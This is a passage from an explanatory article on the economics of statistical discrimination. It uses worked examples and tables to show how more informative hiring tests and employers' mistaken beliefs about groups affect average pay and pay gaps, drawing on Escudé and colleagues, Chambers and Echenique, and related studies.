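Blackwell's theorem also applies to pay if employers know the true distribution of skill in each group. Suppose half the workers in each of two groups are high types, and the first group takes the 80% test while the second takes the 70% test. The table of three tools shows what the employers gain from each applicant, which workers receive as pay in a competitive market. The first group therefore earns $10 a day more on average at either employer. More generally, every employer pays the group with the more informative signals at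 least as much on average. The advantage comes entirely from putting people in more suitable jobs, so an employer who gave every worker the same job, whatever the test result, would pay the groups the same on average.

*A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) shows that a gap between groups can appear even when neither group's signals are more informative than the other's. Its example has three equally common types of worker. The first produces $100 a day at a desk and nothing in a workshop. The other two produce nothing at a desk, but in a workshop the second produces $50 a day and the third $300. Employers use a different test for each group.

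| Group | What the test reveals | Share of group | Best job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First type | 1/3 | Desk | $100 |
| A | Second or third type | 2/3 | Workshop | $175 |
| B | Third type | 1/3 | Workshop | $300 |
| B | First or second type | 2/3 | Desk | $50 |

Group A earns $150 a day on average and group B earns $133. If the first and third types swapped abilities, so that the first produced $300 in the workshop and the third $100 at the desk, the two groups' average earnings would swap too. Chambers and Echenique therefore attribute the gap to employers having different information about the groups, not necessarily better information about either.

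Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, use Blackwell's theorem to show that if two equally skilled groups have signals that differ in what they reveal, at least one possible firm pays the groups differently. If one group's signals are more informative, no firm pays that group less. If the signals differ but neither group's are more informative overall, each group earns more at some firms. They conclude that this kind of discrimination is inevitable whenever signals differ. But the result covers every possible firm, including ones with very unusual jobs, and doesn't show how large the pay gaps are at firms that exist.

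A test's accuracy can also determine whether a firm interviews an applicant, if interviews cost money. If the employer in the earlier example lost $100 on each hiring mistake and had to pay $25 to interview an applicant and learn the test result, it would interview applicants who took the 80% test, because the expected gain is $30. The expected gain from interviewing applicants who took the 70% test is less than $25, so the employer would not interview or hire any of them, however skilled they were.

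### Accuracy against fairness

A tool can also be more informative about one group than another. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a tool is always right about group A and right 60% of the time about group B. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A second tool that is right 75% of the time about everyone has a lower overall accuracy but is more informative about group B.

Liang and colleagues use the first tool to show how accuracy and fairness can conflict. They define fairness as a small difference between the two groups' error rates. Half of each group are high types, so without a tool an employer is wrong about half of each group, and the difference is zero. With the tool, the employer is wrong about nobody in group A and 40% of group B, so errors fall for both groups but the difference rises to 40 percentage points.

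A regulator who cared only about that difference would ban the tool. Adding the same noise to everyone's results would narrow the difference, but would eliminate it only if the results became pure chance. If the regulator could treat the groups separately, reversing 40% of group A's results would leave the employer wrong about 40% of each group. This would be as equal as a ban and better for both groups, but much worse for group A than leaving the tool alone.

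More generally, Liang and colleagues call a tool's inputs group-skewed if one group has the lower error rate even under the decision rule that is best for the other group. They prove that accepting more errors for both groups to narrow the gap between them can make sense only if the inputs are group-skewed. They also prove that if a regulator can use group identity and add noise as needed, banning another input is never the best choice, as long as that input would change some decisions in each group. This holds whatever weight the regulator gives to accuracy and fairness.

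The second result has limited use in American hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about university admissions. Since American universities can no longer consider an applicant's race, a university that cares a great deal about fairness may have reason to ignore test scores altogether.

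## How better information changes a group's average pay

Switching to a more informative test never lowers a group's average pay when employers have correct beliefs about the group, but it sometimes does when their beliefs are mistaken. A better test helps employers match people to jobs, which can only raise pay. It also makes them rely less on their beliefs about the group, which raises pay if they underestimate the group and lowers it if they overestimate the group. Escudé and colleagues show how to divide any change in a group's average pay between these two effects, and they prove when each effect is certain to raise or lower pay.

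### Tasks, pay and average pay

The model extends Chambers and Echenique's by allowing employers to be wrong about a group. A task is a list of the values that workers of each skill type would produce in it, and a firm is a set of tasks. For example, a high-type worker might produce $100 a day in a demanding task and a low-type worker nothing, while in a routine task they might produce $75 and $25.

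The firm sees a worker's signal, uses its prior belief q to work out how likely each skill type is, and chooses the task with the highest expected value. Firms compete for workers, so pay equals that value:

pay for signal s = the highest value, across the firm's tasks, of Σ q(θ | s) × a(θ)

Here θ stands for a skill type, a(θ) is what that type produces in task a, and q(θ | s) is the posterior belief, the chance employers give a worker with signal s of being type θ. The sign Σ means adding up, in this case over skill types. A group's average pay is then:

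average pay = Σ P(s) × pay for signal s

P(s) is the share of the group that actually produces signal s, which depends on the true distribution p.

The proof that a more favorable belief never lowers a group's average pay, if more skilled workers produce more in every task, uses Bayes's rule in its odds form, which compares any two skill types:

odds of the higher type after the signal = odds before the signal × (chance that the higher type produces the signal / chance that the lower type does)

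A more favorable belief, in the likelihood-ratio sense, raises the odds before the signal of the more skilled type in every pair of types. The ratio in brackets depends only on the test, so it stays the same. Every worker therefore looks more skilled, whatever the signal, and is worth more in the task the firm had already chosen. If the firm now prefers a different task, the worker must be worth even more there.

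For example, with only the demanding task and the 80% test, employers who raise their estimate of a group from 30% high types to 40% pay workers who pass $73 instead of $63, and workers who fail $14 instead of $10. Because pay rises for both results, the group's average pay rises however many of its members pass.

### What mistaken employers fail to predict

A better test is harder to analyze because it changes both the pay for each result and the number of people who get it. Suppose the firm has only the demanding task, and half of a group are high types but employers believe that 30% are. The firm replaces the 70% test with the 80% test. Randomly reversing one in six of the new results would reproduce the old ones, so we can track how people with each old result score on the new test.

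| Result on the 70% test | Pay before | Employers expect to pass the 80% test | Actually pass it | Average pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | $50.00 | 75% | 83% | $54.24 |
| Fail | $15.52 | 11% | 17% | $18.59 |

Both rows contain more high types than employers think, so more workers pass the new test than employers expect. Workers who pass earn $63 and those who fail earn $10, so the unexpected passes raise the group's average pay from $33 to $36, still below the $50 its members produce on average.

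If the employers' predictions had been right, average pay would not have changed in either row. People who passed the old test would have moved from $50 to either $63 or $10, and their average would have stayed at $50. This holds generally under Bayes's rule, because anyone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it. With a single task, better information therefore changes a group's average pay only if the results differ from what employers predicted.

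### The two effects

The theorem of Escudé and colleagues extends this accounting to firms with several tasks. Let s be a worker's old signal and t the new, more informative one. Four quantities are needed:

- P(s) is the share of the group with old signal s.
- P(t | s) is the share of those people who actually get new signal t.
- Q(t | s) is the share of them whom employers expect to get it, given their belief q.
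- V(a, t) is the value that employers expect in task a from a worker with new signal t, also calculated from q.

The two effects are:

perception-correcting effect = Σ P(s) × [P(t | s) − Q(t | s)] × V(old task for s, t)

instrumental effect = Σ P(s) × P(t | s) × [V(new task for t, t) − V(old task for s, t)]

Each sum runs over every combination of old and new signals. The perception-correcting effect is the value of the results employers failed to predict, measured in the tasks workers already had. The instrumental effect is the extra value employers expect from moving workers to other tasks. The two effects add up exactly to the change in the group's average pay.

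The proof uses a halfway stage at which employers see the new signals and adjust pay, but keep workers in their old tasks. Average pay at this stage is Σ P(s) × P(t | s) × V(old task for s, t). Average pay before the change has the same form with Q(t | s) in place of P(t | s), because a Bayesian employer's old estimate equals the average of the estimates that employer expects to make later. The difference between the two averages is the perception-correcting effect. Letting the firm reassign workers then adds the instrumental effect.

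The instrumental effect is never negative, whether or not employers' belief about the group is accurate, because the new task is by definition the one they think best for a worker with signal t.

The direction of the perception-correcting effect is certain only if more skilled workers produce more in every task and a higher new signal is always stronger evidence of skill. Workers with higher new signals are then worth more to employers in any task. If employers underestimate a group, its workers with any given old signal tend to be more skilled than employers think, so they tend to get higher new signals than employers expect. The effect on the group's average pay is therefore zero or positive. It is zero or negative for a group that employers overestimate, and zero for one they judge correctly.

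So when both conditions hold, better information never lowers the average pay of an under-perceived group. The average pay of an over-perceived group can rise or fall.

### A worked example

In the paper's main example, skill θ is either 0 or 1, and the firm has two tasks, worth θ and θ/2 + 1/4. These are the demanding and routine tasks described above, with one unit equal to $100 a day. At first employers know nothing about individual workers, and then a perfect test reveals each worker's skill. Each column of the table describes a group that employers misjudge badly.

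| | Underestimated group | Overestimated group |
|---|---|---|
| Believed share of high types (q) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| True share of high types (p) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Everyone's task before the test | Routine | Demanding |
| Average pay before the test | $37.50 (3/8) | $75.00 (3/4) |
| Halfway stage: types known, tasks unchanged | $62.50 (5/8) | $25.00 (1/4) |
| Average pay after the test | $81.25 (13/16) | $43.75 (7/16) |
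| Perception-correcting effect | +$25.00 (1/4) | −$50.00 (−1/2) |
| Instrumental effect | +$18.75 (3/16) | +$18.75 (3/16) |

Before the test, employers expect a member of the underestimated group to produce $25 in the demanding task and $37.50 in the routine one, so they put everyone in the routine task. Employers then learn from the test that three-quarters of the group are high types. Once pay reflects the test results, but before anyone changes tasks, the high types earn $75 each and the rest earn $25, an average of $62.50. Moving the high types to the demanding task raises their pay by $25 each, which adds $18.75 to the group's average.

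Members of the overestimated group start in the demanding task, each paid $75 a day. The test shows that only a quarter of them are high types, and the rest produce nothing in that task. If everyone stayed there, average pay would fall to $25. Moving the low types to the routine task raises that average by $18.75, much less than the $50 drop.

The overestimated group had been earning $75 a day while producing $25. The test raises its output to $43.75 but lowers its pay. The underestimated group had been producing $62.50 and earning $37.50, so its employers had unexpectedly been making $25 a day on each worker.

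An overestimated group can gain from the test if employers' mistake is smaller. If half of a group are high types but employers believe that 60% are, every member earns $60 in the demanding task before the test. Average pay rises to $62.50 after the test, because the instrumental effect of $12.50 outweighs the perception-correcting effect of −$10. In this example, the test lowers the group's average pay only if employers believe that more than 62.5% of its members are high types.

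The size of each effect depends on the order of the calculation. Escudé and colleagues correct the beliefs before they move the workers. In the opposite order, the underestimated group's gain would consist of an instrumental effect of $6.25 and a perception-correcting effect of $37.50. Employers deciding whether to buy the test would expect to gain the same $6.25 from reassigning workers. They would underestimate what the test is worth, because they expect to find 25 high types among every 100 workers and would find 75.

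In the theory, an assignment is better if employers expect it to produce more, and they may still be wrong if the test is imperfect. Suppose 90% of a group are high types but employers believe 55% are. With no test, everyone works in the demanding task, earning $55 a day and producing an average of $90. Employers then start using the 70% test. They think 34% of those who fail are high types, so they move everyone who fails to the routine task, but 79% of them are high types. Average pay rises to $63, while average output falls to $85. The instrumental effect is still positive, at $2.66, because it measures the value employers expect, not the value workers produce.

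### Better regarded, better measured and paid less

A good reputation raises a group's average pay, and a more informative test also does so when employers' beliefs are correct. But a group with both advantages can earn less on average than an equally skilled group with neither.

Suppose half of the workers in each of two groups are high types, and the firm has only the demanding task. Employers believe that 75% of the first group are high types and 70% of the second. Only the first group takes the 80% test. Everyone in the untested group earns $70 a day. In the tested group, workers who pass earn $92 and those who fail earn $43. Half of them pass, so the group's average is $68. Employers overestimate both groups, but the test partly corrects their overestimate of the tested one.

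Escudé and colleagues prove that if employers underestimate the group with the worse reputation and the worse test, the other group earns at least as much on average at every firm. The result assumes their two conditions on tasks and signals.

### Where the conditions fail

Two counterexamples show why the theorem needs its conditions. In the first, a firm has only one task, which is worth $100 when a low type does it and nothing when a high type does. Employers who believe that 30% of a group are high types pay each member $70 when they have no other information. If half the group are actually high types, a perfect test cuts average pay to $50, even though employers had underestimated the group's skill.

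One could call the low types "skilled" at this task, but relabeling does not work for a firm whose tasks suit different people, such as the one with a desk and a workshop that Chambers and Echenique describe. No single ranking of its workers is right for both tasks. The change in pay still divides into the same two effects, and the instrumental effect still cannot be negative, but underestimating a group no longer has a clear meaning.

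The other counterexample uses the tool that reveals only whether a worker is middling. Employers hold the same belief as in the earlier example of this tool, but the true shares are different.

| | Low ($0) | Middling ($50) | High ($100) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief (q) | 25% | 25% | 50% | $62.50 |
| True shares (p) | 10% | 30% | 60% | $75.00 |

Employers underestimate this group. Without the tool, they pay each member $62.50. With it, they pay $50 to workers they know to be middling and $67 to everyone else, since they believe that two-thirds of the others are high-skilled. The lower pay goes to 30% of the group instead of the 25% employers expected, so the average falls to $61.67. The tool cannot correct the employers' worst mistake, which was about the number of low-skilled workers, because it gives low-skilled and high-skilled workers the same result.

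The loss is only 83 cents, and with this belief it would be less than $1.40 for any underestimated group. The example proves that the condition is necessary, but it is not evidence that a badly ordered score would usually do much harm to an underestimated group.

### The same theorem about two people who disagree

The perception-correcting effect is closely related to a theorem about disagreement. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove that if Anne and Bob both use Bayes's rule but start with different beliefs, Anne expects better evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to hers, and Bob expects it to bring Anne's closer to his. The result needs conditions like those above, namely that one person's belief is more favorable than the other's in the likelihood-ratio sense and that higher signals are stronger evidence.

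This theorem applies to pay if Bob stands for the employers and the truth replaces Anne's belief. Better evidence then moves the employers' average estimate towards the group's real skill. Escudé and colleagues note that this is the same as their result for firms with a single task. They also let employers choose each worker's task, which matters because an employer who can reassign workers does not pay in simple proportion to estimated skill.

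The bell-curve model from the 1970s shows the same movement in one line. If employers put weight g on the score, their average estimate of a group is:

average estimate = g × true mean + (1 − g) × believed mean

If a group's true mean is 100 but employers believe it is 90, their average estimate is 95 when the weight they give the test, g, is 0.5, and 98 when a better test raises g to 0.8.

Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to voluntary testing. An applicant who thinks an employer underestimates them has a reason to take a test, and a stronger reason if the test is more accurate.

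In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether people expect this. Participants predicted how another person would revise a belief about a neutral or politically charged factual statement after receiving evidence from a source of known accuracy. Participants who shared the other person's initial belief expected no change on average, as the theory predicts. Those who started with a different belief expected the evidence to move the other person towards their own view, but they expected a very accurate source to do this only slightly better than a poor one. Participants also responded too little to the source's accuracy when revising their own beliefs, though to a lesser extent.

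An employer who reacted like this would give too little weight to how good a test was, so the perception-correcting effect would be smaller than the formula implies. But the experiment was about general facts, and people who assess applicants for a living may learn how much to trust a particular test.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The model assumes that competition drives pay up to the value employers expect workers to add. Most evidence suggests that employers keep some of that value. *Monopsony power in the labor market*, a chapter in the Handbook of Labor Economics, reports estimates that wages would typically rise by 15% to 50% if employers lost their power to set them. By these estimates, workers now receive between about two-thirds and seven-eighths of the value they add.

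Escudé and colleagues point out that their conclusions still hold if every worker receives the same fixed share of the expected value. With a share of 80%, the underestimated group in the main example would gain $20 from corrected beliefs and $15 from better assignment, instead of $25 and $18.75.

The share is unlikely to be the same for everyone, though. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) discusses three sources of employers' power: the difficulty of finding another job, workers' differing preferences among employers, and the small number of employers in some markets. Any of these could affect one group more than another. A better test could also change the share, for example if a high score brought a worker competing offers.

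In the model, every firm is also assumed to see the same signals. Workers can send a résumé to any employer, but a score from a screening tool may belong to the firm that bought it. Suppose only one firm has the 80% test and its competitors still use the 70% test. In the earlier example, the competitors offer $50 to people who passed the old test. The firm can identify those who also pass the new one, whom it values at $63, and hire them for little more than $50. It then keeps most of the benefit that would go to workers in the theory. Competitors who realize that it is taking the best applicants may even lower their offers to the rest.

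### Beliefs that employers do not share

Escudé and colleagues say that their account of competitive pay requires all firms to have the same belief about a group. A simple auction shows why. Suppose nobody has information about individuals, the only task is the demanding one, and half of a group are high types. If every firm believes that 30% are, each worker earns $30. If one firm knows the truth, it can hire the whole group for slightly more than $30 and make nearly $20 a day on each worker. If two firms know the truth, they bid against each other until pay reaches $50, and the other firms' mistakes no longer affect pay.

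Competition does not correct overestimates in the same way. If two firms believe that 70% of the group are high types, they bid pay up to $70 and lose $20 a day on each worker they hire. Pay stays too high until the firms notice their mistake or run out of money. When firms' opinions differ and each firm can hire as many people as it likes, pay therefore depends on the second most favorable opinion.

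Workers sort in a similar way in Gary Becker's model of prejudice. As Onuchic describes it, the less prejudiced firms hire only Black workers and the more prejudiced firms hire only white workers, so almost every firm is completely segregated. Real labor markets do not look like this, which suggests that workers cannot easily find and move to the employers who value them most. If so, pay depends on the opinions of ordinary employers as well as those of the two most favorable employers.

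### Signals that employers misread

The theory's optimistic result about underestimated groups probably depends most on the assumption that employers understand the signals. Better information helps such a group because employers give more weight to a better test. If they kept the weight in the bell-curve example at 0.5, their average estimate of the group would stay at 95 however accurate the test became.

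Employers who give good signals too little weight may also change what workers do before they apply. Campos-Mercade and Mengel find that this kind of discrimination discourages able members of disadvantaged groups from getting an education. The model of Escudé and colleagues excludes this effect because the distribution of skill in each group is fixed.

A different misreading can reverse the effect of a better test. Bohren and colleagues mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that an employer believes one group's scores are inflated by a constant amount and subtracts it. Suppose a group's true mean is 100, employers know this, and they wrongly think that its members' scores are 10 points too high, perhaps because they imagine that the group gets more coaching. Their average estimate is then:

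g × (100 − 10) + (1 − g) × 100 = 100 − 10g

The group's average pay is 95 when the test's reliability, g, is 0.5, and 92 when g is 0.8. With a perfect test it falls to 90. Employers give more weight to scores from a more reliable test, but they have wrongly marked this group's scores down. Greater precision therefore makes the underestimate worse, even when employers' belief about the group is correct.

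### Adding market power and frictions inside the firm

Escudé and colleagues deliberately leave misread signals, employers' power over wages and conflicts of interest inside firms out of their decomposition, but they argue that adding them is straightforward in principle. Each would add a term measuring how new information changes the effect of that friction while the task assignment and the other frictions stay fixed.

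They do not work out any of these terms, and we cannot infer a term's direction from its existence. For example, a manager may prefer to keep the best workers in their own team, even when those workers would produce more elsewhere in the firm. A better test could help senior managers identify whom to move, or help that manager identify whom to keep.

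## When better information narrows the pay gap and when it widens it

Better information moves employers' estimate of a misjudged group towards the truth, so if two groups are equally skilled, a better test should bring their pay closer together. This reasoning is part of the case for standardized tests and algorithmic screening. Escudé and colleagues give the example of US rules from 1978, which require an employer's selection procedures either to be scientifically validated or to have no disparate impact on protected groups. This requirement encourages employers to use standardized measures rather than managers' impressions.

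The reasoning is correct in the bell-curve model, where average pay is g × true mean + (1 − g) × believed mean. If two groups have the same true mean and take the same test, subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves:

pay gap = (1 − g) × difference in believed means

The gap doesn't depend on the true mean, so it shrinks as g rises even if employers are wrong about both groups. Bohren and colleagues prove this for the model behind their study of votes on a mathematics website, and add a term for employers who dislike a group. The table uses the earlier numbers, with a skill variance of 100 and believed means of 100 and 90. Its last column adds a dislike worth one point.

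| Variance of the test's error | Weight on the score (g) | Gap from beliefs alone | Gap from beliefs and dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

A very precise test removes almost all of the gap that comes from beliefs and none of the gap that comes from dislike.

This model assumes that employers give a score the same weight whichever group the applicant belongs to, and that everyone does the same job. If either assumption fails, a better test can widen the pay gap.

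### Five conditions for a narrower gap

Escudé and colleagues consider two equally skilled groups that take the same test, where employers regard one group more favorably than the other. They prove that a more informative test cannot widen the gap between the groups under these conditions:

1. More skilled workers produce more in every task.
2. A higher score on the new test is always stronger evidence of skill.
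3. Employers overestimate the better-regarded group or judge it correctly.
4. Employers underestimate the other group or judge it correctly.
5. The new test does not change any worker's task.

The proof uses the two effects from the decomposition of average pay. Under the fifth condition, nobody moves, so the instrumental effect is zero for both groups. The other four conditions ensure that the perception-correcting effect doesn't raise the better-regarded group's pay or lower the other group's.

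The simplest kind of misperception meets the third and fourth conditions. In the example of groups A and B, employers are right about A and underestimate B, and the 80% test cuts the pay gap from $20 a day to $14.

Escudé and colleagues call their five conditions stringent and prove that none is redundant. For each condition, they construct a case in which only that condition fails and the gap grows. These cases don't imply that the gap grows whenever a condition fails.

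Their case for the first condition is less alarming than it sounds, because better information closes the pay gap. It uses the job that only low types do well, so the better-regarded group starts with lower pay, and a perfect test makes pay equal. The gap "grows" only because they define it as the better-regarded group's pay minus the other's, which rises from a negative number to zero. But a job that suits middling workers can produce a real widening. Suppose a middling worker produces $100 a day in it and anyone else produces nothing. The true shares of low, middling and high types are 25%, 50% and 25% in both groups. Employers believe the shares are 10%, 40% and 50% in one group and 50%, 40% and 10% in the other.

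Suppose that in a certain job middling workers each produce $100 and everyone else produces nothing. Without a test, employers pay everyone $40. Then a test identifies the low types. Employers believe that 40 of every 90 remaining workers in the first group are middling, so they pay them $44 each. In the second group they believe it is 40 of every 50, so they pay $80. Three-quarters of each group get this higher pay and the rest get nothing. Average pay is now $33 in the first group and $60 in the second, a $27 gap in favor of the group that employers consider less skilled.

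The second condition rules out tools such as one that reveals only whether a worker is middling. Suppose workers of low, middling and high productivity produce $0, $50 and $100 of output, respectively.

| | Low | Middling | High | Average pay without the tool | Average pay with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the better-regarded group | 10% | 30% | 60% | $75.00 | $75.89 |
| Belief about the other group | 25% | 25% | 50% | $62.50 | $62.08 |
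| Truth about both | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55% | | |

The pay gap grows from $12.50 to $13.81. Employers expected 30 of every 100 workers in the better-regarded group to be middling and 25 of every 100 in the other group, but the tool found 27.5 in each. Workers who are not middling get higher pay, so more of the first group and fewer of the second get it than employers expected. The effect is small, as in the earlier example of this tool.

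### When employers underestimate both groups

Together, the third and fourth conditions require employers to overestimate the share of high types in one group and underestimate it in the other. Escudé and colleagues illustrate a failure of the third condition with an example in which both beliefs are too low. Three-quarters of each group are high types, but employers believe that a quarter of one group and a sixth of the other are. The only job is worth $100 a day when a high type does it and nothing otherwise. Employers then introduce a test that is right 75% of the time.

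| Daily pay | Believed 1/4 high types | Believed 1/6 high types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the test | $25.00 | $16.67 | $8.33 |
| Workers who pass | $50.00 | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| Workers who fail | $10.00 | $6.25 | $3.75 |
| Average with the test | $35.00 | $25.78 | $9.22 |

Both groups gain, as the theory predicts for underestimated groups, but the group employers think less of gains less. Its members pass as often as the other group's (62.5% of the time), but employers are more skeptical about what its passes mean.

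With two skill types and one job, this skepticism can be written as a weight, like g in the bell-curve model. Average pay is again a weighted average of the truth and the belief:

average pay = $100 × [w × p + (1 − w) × q]

w = (2λ − 1)² × q(1 − q) / [m(1 − m)]

Here λ is the test's accuracy and m is the share of the group that employers expect to pass. The weight w is the proportion of the variation in skill that employers expect the test to explain. In the bell-curve model that proportion depends only on the test's error, provided employers are right about how widely skill varies. In the two-type model it also depends on q. An employer who thinks nearly everyone in a group is a low type expects little variation in skill, and so tends to attribute a pass to luck.

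In the example, the weight is 0.20 for the better-regarded group and about 0.16 for the other. Employers misjudge workers in the first group by $50 a day each, and the test corrects $10 of that, or 20%. They misjudge workers in the second group by $58 a day each, but the test corrects only $9.11 of that.

Making the test more accurate widens the gap at first. The gap peaks at about $9.29 when the test is right roughly 79% of the time, and it does not drop below its original $8.33 until accuracy reaches 89%. An employer who kept buying better tests could see the gap grow several times before it shrank.

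How worrying this is depends partly on how we measure the pay gap. Before the test, the lower-paid group earned 67 cents for every dollar the other group earned, and afterwards it earned 74 cents. By this ratio, the usual measure in pay statistics, the test narrowed the gap.

The gap in dollars also widens only if employers are badly mistaken. With the same two beliefs and the same test, it grows only if more than about 55% of each group are high types. At 40%, employers would still badly underestimate both groups, but the gap would shrink to $7.69. Overestimating both groups can also widen the gap. If a quarter of each group are high types, but employers believe that three-quarters of one group and five-sixths of the other are, the test lowers both groups' pay and widens the gap by the same 89 cents.

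These numbers also apply under the second interpretation of the model, in which employers judge each group correctly and a researcher chooses equally skilled subgroups to compare. Suppose a quarter of one group and a sixth of the other really are high types. The test narrows the pay gap from $8.33 to $6.81 if the researcher compares subgroups in which 20% are high types, but widens it to $9.22 if 75% are. Escudé and colleagues make the same point about correspondence studies, where the choice of résumés may determine whether extra information seems to reduce or increase discrimination.

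### When workers change jobs

In Escudé and colleagues' example for the fifth condition, a firm has two tasks, worth θ and 4(2θ − 1), where θ is 1 for a high type and 0 for a low type. With one unit again equal to $100 a day, a high type produces $100 in the routine task and $400 in the demanding one. A low type produces nothing in the routine task and loses the firm $400 a day in the demanding one, perhaps by ruining equipment or offending clients. If r is the chance that a worker is a high type, the worker's expected daily value in dollars is 100r in the routine task and 800r − 400 in the demanding one, so the demanding task is the better choice when r is above 4/7, or about 57%.

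Half of each group are high types, but employers believe the share is 75% in one group and 25% in the other. Both groups take a test with accuracy λ, where λ = 1/2 means the result is pure chance.

| Average daily pay | λ = 1/2 | λ = 9/13 (69%) | λ = 4/5 (80%) | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimated group | $200.00 | $176.96 | $190.66 | $200.00 |
| Underestimated group | $25.00 | $27.88 | $32.42 | $200.00 |
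| Gap | $175.00 | $149.08 | $158.24 | $0.00 |

Although the first four conditions hold, the gap grows by $9 when the firm replaces the 69% test with the 80% test. The gap shrinks as accuracy rises beyond 80%, but it doesn't return to its level under the 69% test until accuracy reaches about 82%. In this example, any test gives a smaller gap than no test, so a firm that introduces its first test will narrow the gap, but a firm that upgrades to a more accurate test may not.

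This happens because the employers' beliefs determine who gets the demanding task. A firm with correct beliefs would give it to everyone who passes a test that is right more than 57% of the time, and would never give it to anyone who fails.

| Accuracy of the test | Best assignment | Overestimated group | Underestimated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Everyone in the routine task | Everyone in the demanding task | Everyone in the routine task |
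| 57% to 69% | Demanding task for those who pass | Everyone in the demanding task | Everyone in the routine task |
| 69% to 80% | Demanding task for those who pass | Demanding task for those who pass | Everyone in the routine task |
| Above 80% | Demanding task for those who pass | Demanding task for those who pass | Demanding task for those who pass |

High scorers from the underestimated group should move to the demanding task once the test's accuracy passes 57%, but employers start with such a low opinion of the group that they don't move them until accuracy passes 80%. Low scorers from the overestimated group should never have the demanding task, but employers keep assigning it to them until accuracy reaches 69%.

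Between 69% and 80%, a better test therefore improves the sorting of only one group, the one already ahead. If everyone in the overestimated group stayed in the demanding task, the better evidence from going from 69% to 80% would cut the group's average pay by $36.30. But moving those who fail the test to the routine task saves the firm enough to add $50.00 to the group's average pay, for a net gain of $13.70. The underestimated group gains $4.54 because employers think slightly better of it, but it gains nothing from sorting because nobody in it changes task.

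Escudé and colleagues call an improvement that meets the fifth condition "slight," but inside this range even a tiny increase in accuracy does not qualify. This is because a few workers who used to fail by mistake now pass, a few who used to pass by mistake now fail, and in the overestimated group each of them changes task. An improvement would qualify if it divided the workers who pass into two grades, both good enough for the demanding task. Firms with a single task meet the condition automatically.

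Bad sorting also lowers output. With a 75% accurate test, workers in the underestimated group all do the routine task, where they produce an average of $50 a day and earn $30. They would produce an average of $112.50 if those who passed did the demanding task. The overestimated group is correctly assigned at that accuracy and also produces an average of $112.50, but earns $185. With a 65% accurate test, everyone in the overestimated group still does the demanding task, where the losses from low types cancel out what high types produce. The group's average output is therefore zero, while its members earn $186 a day.

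Promotions in a real firm show a similar pattern. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) examines 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain, whose supervisors rated their performance and potential. Women got higher ratings than men for performance but lower ones for potential. Meredith Somers reports in an MIT Sloan article that women's potential ratings were 8.3% lower and that women were 14% less likely to be promoted. The potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap.

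The potential ratings were also poor forecasts. Women went on to outperform men with the same rating, including among those close to the line for promotion. If supervisors had judged both sexes correctly, people with the same rating should have done about equally well. The result is what one would expect if a woman needed stronger evidence than a man to get the same rating, like the high scorers stuck in the routine task. But supervisors who simply preferred to promote men could have given the same ratings, and we cannot tell from the comparison what any supervisor believed. The result does suggest that good evidence about current performance is not enough if a more subjective judgment decides who moves up.

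### Nearly perfect information

A perfect test leaves no pay gap between equally skilled groups. Pay changes smoothly as employers become more certain, so a nearly perfect test leaves only a very small gap. Escudé and colleagues prove that any sufficiently accurate test narrows an existing gap, regardless of which way employers are wrong or who changes task.

A test is "sufficiently accurate" here if, for every result it can give, one skill type is far more likely than any other to get that result. How much more likely depends on employers' beliefs, because employers need stronger evidence to conclude that a worker is of a type they think is rare. If they believe that only a sixth of a group are high types, the test must be right about 98% of the time for a pass to make them 90% sure that a worker is a high type. If they believe that half the group are high types, 90% accuracy is enough.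 The groups that employers underestimate most are therefore the last to benefit fully from a better test.

The whole analysis assumes that everyone takes the test. Kartik and colleagues study what happens if applicants know something about their own ability and can decide whether to pay for a test. Those who expect to do well take it, and employers rate all of them as better than average before seeing any results. The least able test-taker benefits from being grouped with the others and would lose more of that benefit if the test were more accurate, so a more accurate test attracts fewer people. The model does not deal with groups, and everyone in it starts with the same correct belief, but it gives a reason to doubt that a voluntary test would reach all the workers whose skill employers underestimate.

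### Hiding the group from the employer

Employers cannot apply different beliefs to two groups if they don't know which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose the firm with two tasks uses the 80% test but removes all information about group membership. Because the groups are the same size, the firm's belief about an unidentified applicant is the average of 75% and 25%, or 50%, which happens to be correct.

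| With the 80% test | Overestimated group | Underestimated group | Either group, identity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of workers who pass | $338.46 | $57.14 | $240.00 |
| Pay of workers who fail | $42.86 | $7.69 | $20.00 |
| Average pay | $190.66 | $32.42 | $130.00 |
| Average output | $130.00 | $50.00 | $130.00 |

(At exactly 80%, employers are indifferent about which task to give workers from the underestimated group who pass. The table assumes that they stay in the routine task.)

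The gap disappears, which a better test could not achieve unless it were perfect. The underestimated group's output rises from $50 to $130, because those who pass now get the demanding task. The overestimated group does the same work as before and loses $61 a day in pay. Hiding group membership would also have removed any gap that came from dislike of the group.

Hiding group identity equalizes average pay even when employers' pooled belief is wrong, because both groups have the same mix of skills and pass the test at the same rate. But a wrong pooled belief makes pay equally wrong for both. Suppose three-quarters of each group are high types, but employers believe the shares are a quarter and a sixth. A firm that uses the 75% test and hides the group would pay each group an average of $30.60 a day, though both produce $75. Compared with a firm that sees the group, the better-regarded group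 would lose $4.40 a day and the other would gain $4.82. Hiding identity would solve the problem if employers were wrong only about the size of the difference between groups, but a mistake they make about both groups can be corrected by a better test and not by hiding identity.

### When blindness misleads

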